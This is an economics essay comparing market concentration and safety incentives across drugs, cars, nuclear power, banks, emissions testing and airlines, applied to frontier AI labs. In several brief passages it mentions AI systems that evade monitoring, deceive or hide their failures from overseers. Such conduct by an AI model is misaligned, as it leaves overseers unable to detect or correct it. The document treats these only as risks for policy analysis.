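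Suppose a new way of testing models would cost 40 to develop and save each of three equal labs 20 in accident costs. If rivals can copy it immediately, the lab that develops it spends 40 to save 20, so no lab develops it. A monopolist with the business of all three would spend 40 to save 60, so it would develop the method.

Suppose another safety method costs the same but saves only 10 per lab. Customers can see the difference, rivals can't copy it, and its inventor would earn 35 in profit from customers who switch. One of the three labs would develop it, because it would gain 45 in total. The monopolist would save 30 but have no rivals' customers to win, so it would not develop the method.

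| Safety method (cost 40) | Gain to one of three labs | Gain to a monopolist |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to copy, saves 20 per lab | 20 | 60 |
| Hard to copy, saves 10 per lab, attracts customers | 45 | 30 |

Concentration should therefore help research that is easy to copy and that customers don't notice, which may describe much of the work on preventing a loss of control. It should do less for visible improvements in reliability. Neither a monopolist nor a competitor has a financial reason to prevent harm to third parties unless someone makes it pay for that harm.

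There is some evidence for this pattern in ordinary research. Shapiro cites Lee (2005), who studied Korean manufacturing and predicted that the effect of concentration would depend on how well a firm's research translated into market share. Where that link was weak, more concentrated industries did more research. Where it was strong, research was either lower in more concentrated industries or highest at intermediate levels of concentration. If labs can protect their training methods better than their safety findings, concentration could shift research towards safety. But the Korean data are about commercial research, so applying them to AI safety is an extrapolation.

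A monopolist might also neglect promising ideas. Shapiro argues that several firms working on the same problem tend to try a wider range of approaches than a single firm does, and mentions that Intel found it very difficult to develop two competing chip designs at once. A lab with no rivals could put all its safety researchers on one method, with nobody outside the lab to show that another works better.

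Once a safety method exists, copying it makes every lab's systems safer. Arrow pointed out that knowledge should ideally be free to everyone who can use it, but that nobody has a reason to produce it if it is given away. The three labs could solve this by sharing the cost of the first method. Each would pay about 13, save 20 and stay independent. A government could also pay for the research and publish the results.

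Another option is to require safer products. Ghosal and Ni cite research by Lee, Veloso and colleagues which found that American emissions standards led carmakers to patent more emissions-control technology. A safety standard might similarly push AI developers towards safety research, regardless of how many developers there were.

### What patent counts leave out

Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation even in the car industry. Ghosal and Ni counted an average of 333 American patents a year for General Motors, but only 28 for BMW and 25 for Volkswagen, and couldn't explain why German companies with a reputation for innovation had so few. Patent data may also miss some of the most important inventions. Ghosal and Ni describe a model by Anton and Yao in which firms patent small improvements but keep large ones secret, because a patent would help rivals imitate them. An AI lab that discovered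 a much better way to train models would have the same reason to keep it secret.

A patent count also doesn't separate inventions that make a technology safer from those that make it more powerful. In a similar count for AI, a method for detecting deceptive models would add as much as a method for training stronger ones, although the first could reduce the risk of losing control and the second could increase it. Weighting patents by citations doesn't solve this problem, because inventors may cite a dangerous idea as often as a safe one.

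Successful research can make an AI system more dangerous, since a system that can't plan or evade monitoring is unlikely to escape control. Studies of competition generally treat successful innovation as a benefit, which is reasonable for most products, but more innovation in AI could raise the risk of losing control, lower it, or do both at different times.

Patent counts also measure the total output of a firm or industry, while the time left for safety work depends on when the first lab reaches a dangerous capability. Two labs that merged could produce fewer inventions than they would have separately and still reach that capability sooner, if they put all their computing power into one model.

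## When customers reward safety, and what product recalls show

Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. A travel agency that uses an AI system to answer questions will pay more for one that doesn't invent refund rules, so a developer can profit from making its system more reliable. Market structure helps determine how much of this safety customers get, because it affects which customers a firm has to please and how easily the others can leave.

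### The monopolist's last buyer

In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence analysed a monopolist that chooses both the price and the quality of its product. If everyone pays the same price, the monopolist can't charge more than the customer least willing to pay will accept without losing that customer. An improvement is therefore profitable only if that customer would pay enough extra to cover its cost, however much the other customers want it.

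Suppose a monopolist sells 100 licences for a coding assistant and could add a feature that asks for confirmation before deleting files. The feature would cost 3 per licence. The average buyer values it at 5, but the last buyer, a student who backs up everything, values it at 2. To keep the student, the monopolist can raise its price by only 2, so it would lose 1 on every licence. It may therefore leave the feature out, although adding it would cost 300 and be worth 500 to customers.

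A monopolist can also provide too much quality. If the last buyer valued a feature at 4 and the average buyer at 2, the monopolist would add it and raise the price by 4, although the feature would cost more than it was worth to customers as a whole. Which mistake is more likely depends on which buyers care most about quality. In *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, Sibly (2003) reworked Spence's model and identified realistic preferences under which a monopolist's quality is too low. The same may be true of AI if the keenest buyers are banks and hospitals, which have a lot to lose from mistakes, and the last buyers are casual users.

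A competitor could help by selling a safer assistant for an extra 4, which would attract customers who value the feature at 5. The monopolist could do the same by selling two versions, if it could add the feature for only some customers. That is easy for a confirmation button, but harder for safety that comes from training the model, because every customer uses the same weights. Several developers with differently trained models could serve cautious and casual customers separately.

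A regulator could instead require the feature, but would need to know what it is worth to the average customer. Market prices don't reveal this, because they depend on the customer who is only just willing to buy. Spence suggested that limiting a monopolist's rate of return might have advantages when the firm also controls quality. But a regulator who knew what every customer would pay for the feature would still have to account for harm to people other than the firm and its customers.

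### Competition among companies that deploy AI

The company that trains an AI model is often not the one that offers it to customers, and the two can have different reasons to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs but sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then faces a fine or damage to its reputation.

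The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training is better suited to its work but helps only that agency.

Competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. It has an incentive to invest in winning those customers, even though the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch.

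The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms with moderately similar products. It assumes that doubling safety training halves the avoidable cost of mistakes, and that the firms do at least some of the training themselves. The figures show the amount of safety training behind each firm's product, where 100 is the amount chosen when two firms compete.

| Number of firms | Competing firms choose | Best for industry profit | Best for profit and customers combined |
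|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 3 | 93 | 72 | 102 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Investing more than is best for industry profit isn't necessarily wasteful. With fewer than seven firms in this example, competitors still invest less than would be best if we count customers' gains from cheaper products. The ideal amount would be higher still if we also counted the harm customers suffer from the chatbot's mistakes.

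In Tsoy's model, adding firms tends to make products less safe when there are few firms and safer when there are many. Each firm sells less when it has more rivals, so it gains less from reducing the cost of mistakes on each sale and does less safety training. Competition also widens the gap between the amount of training firms choose and the amount that would maximise industry profit. The provider has the opposite incentive, because its training is worth more when more firms use it. With enough firms, the provider may do so much training that the firms do none themselves.

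The provider may still invest too little, because it profits from safety only through its fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms. Suppose the firms pay a subscription, the provider gets half of the gain, and its training has sharply diminishing returns for the firms' work (an exponent of 0.5 in the model). The provider would then do only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as the firms also train the model, they make up the difference, so their products are just as safe, but making them safe costs more. Products can become less safe if it would have been best for the provider to do all the training.

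In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety never reduces safety, but a very strict one could lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Fines for accidents raise safety investment but lower profits.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers small, frequent errors that cost a firm money each time and become rarer in a predictable way as developers add training data. Nobody has found a similar pattern for loss of control, and a company whose system escaped control might pay for only a tiny part of the damage. The main results also assume a single AI provider and concern competition between businesses that use AI, so they don't show whether a fourth or fifth frontier lab would make the models themselves safer.

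### Drug makers with many rivals

*Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) describes earlier research in which competition clearly improves quality if a regulator fixes the price, presumably because firms can then attract customers only by offering better quality. When firms set their own prices, some studies found that competition raises quality and others found that it lowers it.

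Ball and colleagues tested this on American medicines. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 made it easier to sell generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. A company making a generic has to show that the drug is equivalent to the original, but doesn't have to repeat the original's long clinical trials. The company can't change the drug's design but can choose its own workers, machines and suppliers, so differences in quality between copies of the same drug should come mostly from how companies make them.

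*Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health* (Roddel, 2018) summarises a study of 939 recalls at 64 firms between 2002 and 2014. The researchers measured competition using the Food and Drug Administration's annual list of approved drugs. Firms that faced more competition had more Class 1 and Class 2 recalls, which involve defects that could cause death or medically reversible harm. They had fewer Class 3 recalls, which cover minor problems such as small labelling errors and leave managers more choice about whether to act.

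The increase in serious recalls suggests that firms cut corners to keep their prices low. In Medical Xpress' *Price competition for generic drugs linked to increase in manufacturing-related recalls* (2018), Shah says firms may hire less experienced workers, service their machines less often or buy cheaper ingredients. Changes in quality don't explain the fall in minor recalls as easily, since careless manufacturing should produce small defects as well as large ones. The researchers suspect that managers under competitive pressure keep quiet about small problems when they can.

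Some defects are too dangerous to ignore. In 2008, Actavis recalled the heart drug Digitek after finding pills with twice the dose on the label (Hardy, 2018, *Cheaper Drugs at What Cost?*). Hardy also reports that generics with several makers were recalled more often than brand-name drugs with a single maker. This comparison can't show that monopoly itself reduces recalls, because a company with a monopoly on a drug usually also earns much more per pill and so has more money to spend on quality.

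### What buyers can see

Cutting corners is profitable only if customers don't notice. Ball (2025) argued in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* that almost nobody who buys, prescribes or takes a generic drug can tell a good one from a bad one. Everyone assumes the quality is high enough, so manufacturers compete on cost.

In experiments with thousands of participants, Ball and another group of researchers tested drug labels that showed the country of manufacture and a quality rating out of five stars. Consumers and pharmacists preferred a five-star drug from China or India to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. When labels showed only the country, they preferred American drugs to Chinese and Indian ones. These were choices in an experiment, but they suggest that many customers would reward quality if they could see it.

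Patients rarely choose between manufacturers, because wholesalers and pharmacies do it for them. *In Defense of the Middleman* (Ishitani, 2025) examines how these professional buyers reacted to government quality announcements between 2000 and 2022. In that period, manufacturers recalled 12% of drugs because of risks to patients, and 57% of factories failed inspections, counting the milder of two failing grades. Buyers cut their purchases of a drug by 60% after a recall, and the effect lasted up to ten years, but they hardly changed their purchases after a failed inspection.

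Ishitani concludes that the buyers care more about supply interruptions than about low quality. They are willing to pay 2% more for each 10% reduction in the probability of a future recall, which gives manufacturers a reason to be reliable as well as cheap. Ishitani estimates that informed buyers raise the share of drugs without recalls by 27%. Competition can therefore reward some safety even when the final customer can't observe it, as long as an intermediary monitors it and stands to lose from failures.

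AI customers may be similar. A business that rents access to a model will notice if the model goes offline or deletes files, and can switch to another one. The business has less reason to switch if the model does badly in a test of whether it evades monitoring, unless it expects that problem to interrupt its own work. If so, the number of labs affects how hard they compete to avoid the faults that customers notice, but may have little effect on how hard they try to avoid the others.

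### Dominant firms and recalls

A study of many industries suggests the opposite of the drug study. *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013), a preliminary draft, covers 816 recalls by publicly traded US companies between 2006 and 2010. Of these, 139 were of cars, 356 of food, drugs and medical devices, and 321 of other consumer goods.

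The researchers compared firms that had recalls with firms in the same industries that had none. A firm had a 6.73% chance of a recall in an average year. The table shows how much this chance changed when one characteristic rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th, with the others at their median.

| Characteristic | Change in chance of a recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Firm's stock market value | +11.69 |
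| Share of the industry's workers in unions | +4.14 |
| Industry's Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +1.29 |
| Firm's debt | +1.28 |
| Firm's market share | +0.49 |
| Firm's spending on research and development | −1.30 |

Firms with larger market shares had more recalls, as did firms in more concentrated industries. Both results held when Kini and colleagues compared each industry with itself over time. They suggest that a dominant firm can let its quality slip without losing many customers. They cite earlier research that found lower quality in concentrated airline and supermarket markets, and improvements at supermarkets when a competitor such as Walmart arrived.

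The effect of market share is small, however, and other things could explain part of it. Large firms sell more products, so they have more chances to make a defective one. The researchers controlled for this using each firm's stock market value, which only roughly tracks how much it sells. They also left out recalls that no news source covered, and a dominant firm's recalls are probably more likely to make the news.

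The result is also missing from the abstract of their published article, *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017). The article focuses on debt, and its abstract doesn't mention market share or concentration. The draft is therefore weak evidence that dominance causes recalls.

The draft and the drug study may not conflict, because they measure competition differently. Ball and colleagues looked at competition between products, while Kini and colleagues used broad industry categories. A company could have a large share of all drug sales while each of its pills competes with ten copies. It would face intense competition by the drug study's measure but be dominant by the draft's.

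The draft also tests whether companies benefit from a rival's recall. Over the eleven days around an announcement, the recalling firm's shares lost an average of 1.72% relative to the market. Its rivals' shares also fell slightly, perhaps because investors expected stricter regulation or thought customers would lose confidence in the whole type of product. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a firm gains when its rivals have more costly accidents. If an accident at one AI company made customers distrust all AI, careful companies would gain less from their good records but have more reason to support a common safety rule.

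### Defects that companies don't admit

A recall happens only if a product has a defect, somebody finds it, and the company or a regulator decides to act. Suppose one company sells 10 dangerously defective products and recalls 9, while another sells 20 and recalls 6. The second has fewer recalls but leaves 14 dangerous products on sale, compared with 1 for the first.

Ball explains in The Conversation that firms issue nearly all recalls of medical products voluntarily. In one of Ball's studies, managers were less likely to recall a medical device if they thought doctors would spot the defect before using it. Managers who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking also recalled products less often, perhaps because they waited for more data. Two firms with identical products could therefore have different recall records because different people run them.

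Carmakers also seem to time their recalls. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, analysed 3,117 American car recalls over 48 years and found that 73% of them came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The first company's share price fell by up to 67% more than those of the companies that followed. The advantage of following shrank over time, so a company that was waiting had a reason to announce its own recall soon after the first.

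*Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) describes two recalls that came late even though the companies already knew about serious defects. Toyota recalled cars for unintended acceleration, which the researchers associate with 37 deaths, and General Motors recalled cars for faulty ignition switches, which they associate with 124. American rules don't require carmakers to report when they first learned of a defect, so outsiders can't easily measure the delay. Makers of drugs and medical devices do have to report that date.

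Delays of this kind depend partly on having competitors, since a monopolist has no other company's bad news to draw attention away from its own. But a monopolist might also delay a recall, because its customers couldn't go elsewhere if they found out. The clusters in *Hiding in the Herd* could also have innocent causes, such as several carmakers buying the same faulty part. They show that the timing of recalls isn't independent, but not how it would change with fewer firms in the industry.

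The clearest evidence that recalls depend on more than defects comes from China. *Do multinationals discriminate?* (Geng and Shi, 2024), a preliminary paper, compares car models sold in both China and the United States between 2004 and 2020. Carmakers that recalled a model in the United States also recalled it in China only 12% to 13% of the time. In Taiwan, where carmakers must act on foreign recalls that apply to local cars, the rate was above 74% between 2008 and 2016.

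Some of the gap could reflect real differences between the cars, since it was larger for models made in China than for imported ones. But it shrank after a 2012 regulation required carmakers to tell the Chinese authorities about foreign recalls, and it also shrank when official Chinese news outlets covered the American recall. Neither the regulation nor the news coverage could repair cars already sold, so both must have worked mainly by changing what companies admitted.

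Geng and Shi's model of this choice shows why. Suppose a recall costs a carmaker 60 in repairs and lost sales. If the carmaker hides the defect and somebody discovers it, the carmaker pays the 60 anyway, plus a fine of 40. With a 30% chance of discovery, hiding the defect costs 30 on average, so the carmaker hides it. A recall is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 60%, or above 30% if the fine is 140.

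Customers can make this problem worse by punishing recalls more severely. If a recall cost 160 and the fine stayed at 40, the carmaker would hide the defect unless the chance of discovery was above 80%. The 60% fall in purchases that Ishitani found after drug recalls could have the same effect. It gives companies a reason to make fewer defective drugs, but also a reason to look for excuses not to recall the defective ones. Customer demand improves safety most when customers hear about defects from somebody other than the manufacturer.

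None of these studies isolates the effect of market concentration on car recalls. Mukherjee and colleagues studied timing, Geng and Shi compared countries with different rules, and the main results in Kini and colleagues' draft combine cars with other products. Even a study that did isolate the effect would need to separate defects from disclosure, because fewer recalls after a merger could mean safer cars or a more secretive company.

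Reports from outsiders can help because manufacturers have less control over them than over recalls, though the reports are imperfect. Ball's Senate testimony describes research on serious adverse events, meaning serious harm to patients that people outside the company can report. Generic drugs made in India had over 50% more of these events than equivalent drugs made in the United States, particularly among older drugs. When American inspectors visited Indian factories unannounced, the odds of the worst grade were nearly 250% higher than when they announced visits to the same factories. These comparisons are between countries and inspection methods, so they don't show the effect of concentration either.

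Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness as recall counts. A lab that looks hard for failures and publishes them may appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look. More competition could cause more failures, make labs less willing to report them, or both. If it did both, the published count might hardly change.

### Debt, margins and money for safety

A company's financial slack, meaning the money it has left after unavoidable costs and debts, may explain some of these results better than the number of its rivals does. Suppose a company can save 10 this year by skipping factory maintenance, but would then face 30 in expected recall costs next year. A company with money in the bank does the maintenance, but one that can't repay its lenders without the 10 may skip it, because next year's recall matters little if it goes bankrupt this year. If the recall then ruins the company, its lenders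 bear part of the loss.

An article by Kini and colleagues supports this explanation. Firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to have recalls, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The researchers found the same pattern when outside events reduced cash flow across whole industries in two cases. Firms with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls. These firms had probably agreed to the due dates before they could foresee the crisis, so poor quality is unlikely to have caused the debt.

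This is better evidence of causation than anything in the recall studies about concentration, but it doesn't prove that debt has the larger effect. In the 2013 draft, high debt and high concentration raised the chance of a recall by almost the same amount.

Competition could also affect safety by reducing slack. When more companies sell the same generic drug, its price falls and each maker has less money for staff and equipment. Ball suggests that older generics made in India have more adverse events partly because their profit margins are thinner. If so, the number of rivals would matter mostly because it affects profits. Three companies in a price war could have less slack than ten companies with loyal customers, and a monopolist with large debts could have less than either.

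AI labs' sales are also a poor guide to their slack. A lab with high revenue may have committed most of it to years of cloud computing, while a smaller one may have a rich parent company that can wait for a return. A merger would make safety work easier to afford if it raised profits, but harder if the merged lab had to borrow heavily to finance the deal. A government could also increase slack without changing the number of labs, for example by subsidising safety research.

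A lab with money to spare may not want to spend it on safety. It could buy more chips instead of testing its models for longer. The companies in the recall studies had an extra reason to be careful, because unsafe drugs and cars mostly harm the people who use them, and those people can stop buying. That reason is much weaker in industries whose accidents also harm people who aren't customers.

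## Safety records where accidents harm outsiders

A reactor meltdown can drive thousands of people from their homes, including many who never bought electricity from the plant. When a large bank fails, taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue, and businesses that never dealt with the bank may be unable to borrow. Such accidents are rare, can cost more than the responsible company owns, and mostly harm outsiders, so they resemble a loss of control over AI more closely than faulty cars or medicines do.

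When accidents are rare, a record without one is weak evidence of safety. If each of 48 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the group would have a 95% chance of going ten years without one. If new owners doubled the risk, that chance would still be 91%, so ten years without an accident couldn't show whether the owners were careful. Researchers instead count smaller failures and assume that these become more frequent when a disaster becomes more likely.

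### Selling half the reactors

For four decades, utilities ran all American nuclear plants, usually as local monopolies whose prices regulators set to cover their costs. In the late 1990s, many states began to deregulate electricity, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to compete in wholesale markets. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that deregulation and the shift to larger owners were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time shut down.

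Some policymakers had warned that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. For example, if emergency shutdowns fell by 0.5 a year at sold reactors and by 0.3 at the others, this method would attribute a fall of 0.2 to the sales, because the other 0.3 occurred in both groups.

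Hausman looked at fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' radiation exposure, and unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare, so Hausman concludes only that safety didn't get worse and may have improved. The sold reactors also ran for more hours, which gave them more chances for something to go wrong.

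In Davis and Wolfram's preliminary draft (2011), reactors averaged 0.73 automatic emergency shutdowns a year between 1999 and 2009. The sales were associated with a fall of about 30%, or roughly one fewer shutdown per reactor every four or five years. The fall wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5%.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The evidence that the sales made reactors safer is therefore weak, but none of these studies found that the sales made them more dangerous.

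### Why running a reactor for profit might make it safer

Market prices gave the new owners a strong reason to prevent breakdowns. At a wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a typical plant with two reactors earns about $120,000 an hour, so a 30-day shutdown costs about $86 million. A utility with regulated prices could pass most of that cost to its customers. The new owners did cut costs elsewhere. Among the few plants for which Davis and Wolfram had data, average employment fell by 18% at those sold and by about 6.5% at those the utilities kept.

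The same incentive could make an owner reluctant to shut down a reactor that needs repairs. Taylor and Wolak (2012) point out in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that wholesale prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn almost $30 million above its running costs in ten hours, compared with $400,000 at a more normal price of $55. Counts of emergency shutdowns might not reveal that an owner is delaying repairs, because the reactor may keep running without triggering its safety systems.

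Lost revenue is also a poor incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because an owner's losses stop growing long before the public's do. The Price-Anderson Act limits the liability of American nuclear plants, and *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the coverage the Act required at about $660 million. An accident that did $20 billion of damage to outsiders would have exceeded that coverage about thirty times over. Hausman therefore argues that nuclear plants always need strict safety regulation, and that a plant about to close needs it even more, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

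### Owners, prices and fleets

The sales gave reactors new owners, who began to sell electricity at market prices, and also moved many reactors into larger fleets. Only the move into larger fleets is a form of concentration.

Davis and Wolfram tried to separate the effect of fleet size from that of the sales. Each additional reactor a company operated was associated with a 0.48 percentage point increase in its other reactors' output as a share of design capacity. The average reactor belonged to a company that ran fewer than three others before the sales and more than six others by 2009. Fleet growth would therefore explain perhaps 2 of the roughly 10 percentage points gained.

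The effect of fleet size on output wasn't statistically significant in the main comparison, but it was among reactors that utilities never sold. Larger fleets could plausibly raise output because a company with many reactors can keep its own specialists for refuelling, which each reactor needs only about every eighteen months, and can apply what it learns at one plant to the others. But the draft doesn't test whether larger fleets had fewer emergency shutdowns.

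The effects of new ownership and market prices are harder to separate because the two usually came together. But California's Diablo Canyon plant kept the same owner when regulators began paying a fixed price for each unit of electricity in 1988, and its output rose substantially. This suggests that a plant can improve without a new owner if it earns more by running well, although similar schemes in other states had mixed results.

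In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) extended the analysis to almost all the world's nuclear plants and found that deregulation brought large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but modest gains or none in other countries. Benson also describes earlier research that credited France's high reliability to its standard reactor designs and its single national monopoly, which made it easier to spread lessons between plants. American reactors later overtook French ones, and between 2009 and 2018 they were available 92% of the time, compared with 73% for French reactors. A monopoly can clearly learn quickly, but its lead in reliability may not last.

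The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversaw both groups of reactors and could close any of them, and its inspections didn't change with ownership. Ten reactors were shut for a year or more between 1996 and 1998, when NRC inspectors found dozens of problems at several plants. Utilities later sold seven of the ten, so some of the improvement after the sales could have been recovery from a bad period. The estimated gain in output shrank when Davis and Wolfram excluded these shutdowns, but it remained large.

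The comparison can't show what would have happened without the NRC. Owners who neglect a plant's safety risk losing money if the NRC closes it, and Hausman thinks the safety result depends heavily on that threat.

### Operators that police each other

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other operators realised that another accident anywhere could end the country's nuclear industry, since electricity could be generated in other ways. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of the utility Detroit Edison told them, in a speech that Taylor and Wolak quote.

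That December, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to inspect plants and trains their staff. INPO gathers the chief executives once a year and shows them a ranking of every company's plants, from one (best) to five (worst). One executive called this "management by embarrassment". When the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania failed to fix problems that INPO had found repeatedly, an industry panel criticised them so harshly that the company's board pushed its top managers into early retirement.

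INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but executives worried that the reports might be used against them, and inspectors softened their language. It now sends each report only to the plant's owner. This produces franker criticism, but outsiders can't check whether the inspectors are strict enough.

Taylor and Wolak see this arrangement as an important reason nuclear safety improved, and suggest that banks study it. But INPO didn't need a concentrated industry. American reactors still had 45 separate operators in 1995, more than fifteen years after INPO began. Its members also had little to lose by helping each other, because most were local monopolies when it started. A safer plant in Ohio didn't take customers from one in Florida.

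Banks never developed an equivalent. Taylor and Wolak suggest that banks had less reason to fear for their industry's survival, because governments consider finance essential. Official inspection was weaker too. Before the 2008 crisis, a dedicated regulator failed to stop the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from guaranteeing increasingly risky home loans. The companies meanwhile lobbied politicians and found jobs for officials' friends and relatives.

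### Banks with profits to protect

Banking offers a more direct test of whether market power makes companies careful. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why American deposit insurance worked well for decades but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. The insurance protects depositors if a bank fails, and at the time it cost banks the same however much risk they took. A bank could therefore take risks with insured deposits, keep the profits and leave the insurer with most of the losses.

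Keeley argues that banks had previously had too much to lose. Limits on competition gave them a stream of future profits, which would disappear if they failed. The value of those profits is called the charter value. Suppose a bank can earn a safe 10 this year, or take a gamble that has an 80% chance of earning 30 and otherwise destroys the bank. The gamble earns an average of 24 this year, but it carries a 20% chance of losing the charter value.

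| Charter value | Bank's total value if it plays safe | Bank's expected value if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 104 |
| 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 60 | 64 |

If new competition reduced the charter value from 100 to 50, a careful bank would become reckless. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

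Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argue that market power can have the opposite effect by changing how borrowers behave. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans. Suppose a company borrows 100 and can choose a safe project that returns 120, or a risky one that has a 50% chance of returning 130 and otherwise returns nothing. If the company has to repay 105, it gains 15 from the safe project and an average of 12.5 from the risky one. If it has to repay 112, it gains 8 from the safe project and an average of 9 from the risky one, so the higher interest rate gives it a reason to choose the risky project. The bank may then fail because its customers took more risk, even if its managers wanted to be careful.

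Martinez-Miera and Repullo combine the two effects in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010). Lower interest rates reduce defaults, but also reduce the income a bank collects from borrowers who repay. If we ignore a bank's other costs and its capital, a bank with 100 equal loans can survive four complete defaults when it charges 5% interest, and nine when it charges 10%. Competition therefore makes banks safer only if the lower rates prevent enough defaults to make up for the lost income.

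In the model, the risk of bank failure generally follows a U-shaped curve as the number of banks grows. It falls at first, mainly because borrowers take less risk, then rises because added competition reduces the income that covers losses. The initial fall requires high interest rates, and even a few competing banks might not charge enough for it to occur.

### What the banking record shows

Boyd and de Nicoló called the evidence available in 2005 "mixed", and a later review supports that judgement. Havránek and Žigraiová's *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that, on average, competition had little effect on stability, even after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. Results tended to vary with how studies defined competition and stability.

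Competition could still matter even if its average effect is near zero. If the U-shaped curve is right, competition would make some banking systems safer and others more fragile, and these effects could cancel out in the average. *Navigating the Competition-Stability Nexus in Financial Services* (Calice, 2025) therefore proposes that regulators adjust their rules to a financial system's current position on the curve relating competition to stability.

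Failures also change market structure, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. An OECD (2025) paper on bank regulation and competition discusses the British bank Lloyds' takeover of HBOS during the financial crisis and UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse in 2023. In such cases, a crisis makes the industry more concentrated. A researcher who looked only at the years afterwards might conclude that concentration had caused the crisis or the calm that followed.

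Gan's model of three racing AI labs closely parallels Keeley's argument. If each lab's ordinary business tripled in value and the prize stayed the same, the prize's share of the industry's value would fall from half to a quarter. The hurdle for accepting a month's delay would then fall from 8.25% to 4.5%. Labs with more to protect would race less, but a merger could cancel this effect if it enlarged the prize along with the business.

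### Garages that pass dirty cars

Competition can also weaken inspections. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. The tests protect everyone who breathes the air, but the driver chooses the garage and usually wants to pass.

Garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car failed, which suggests that competition made strict testing more expensive. Suppose a regular customer is worth 100 to a garage, and the expected penalty for passing a dirty car is 20. If 10% of customers leave after their car fails, failing a dirty car costs the garage 10 on average, so it has no financial reason to cheat. If nearby rivals raise that share to 30%, the average cost rises to 30, which is more than the penalty, and the garage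 makes more money by passing the car.

Bennett and colleagues also found signs that new garages used lenient testing to attract their first customers, at least where the rules restricted prices. A garage that can't offer a cheaper test has to compete in some other way, and drivers value leniency. The state could weaken this incentive without reducing the number of garages, either by assigning cars to garages or by secretly retesting some cars and raising the penalty for false passes.

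### Airlines with less money

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the pattern was stronger among smaller carriers. This is consistent with companies cutting back on safety when they have little money to spare.

Competition could therefore make flying more dangerous if it reduced airlines' profits. But the study measures profits, not the number of competitors, and poor management could cause both losses and accidents. American airlines' accident rates kept falling after Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, so any harm from competition was smaller than the improvements from other causes, such as better aircraft.

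Airlines are a weaker parallel to loss of control, because most victims of a crash are the airline's own passengers or crew.

### Which conditions frontier AI shares

| Industry | Who bears most of the harm | Who inspects | Is failure visible? | Can firms learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Neighbours and taxpayers | A federal agency and INPO | Shutdowns are, but the risk of a meltdown isn't | Yes, the industry survived Three Mile Island |
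| Banking | Taxpayers, insurers and other businesses | Several government agencies | Often only in a crisis | Some do, after a rescue |
| Emissions testing | Everyone who breathes the air | Private garages under state rules | Rarely | Yes, if the state catches them |
| Airlines | Passengers and crew | A federal agency | Yes | Usually |
| Frontier AI | Mostly outsiders | Mainly the labs and outside evaluators | Not if a system hides it | After small failures, but perhaps not after a large one |

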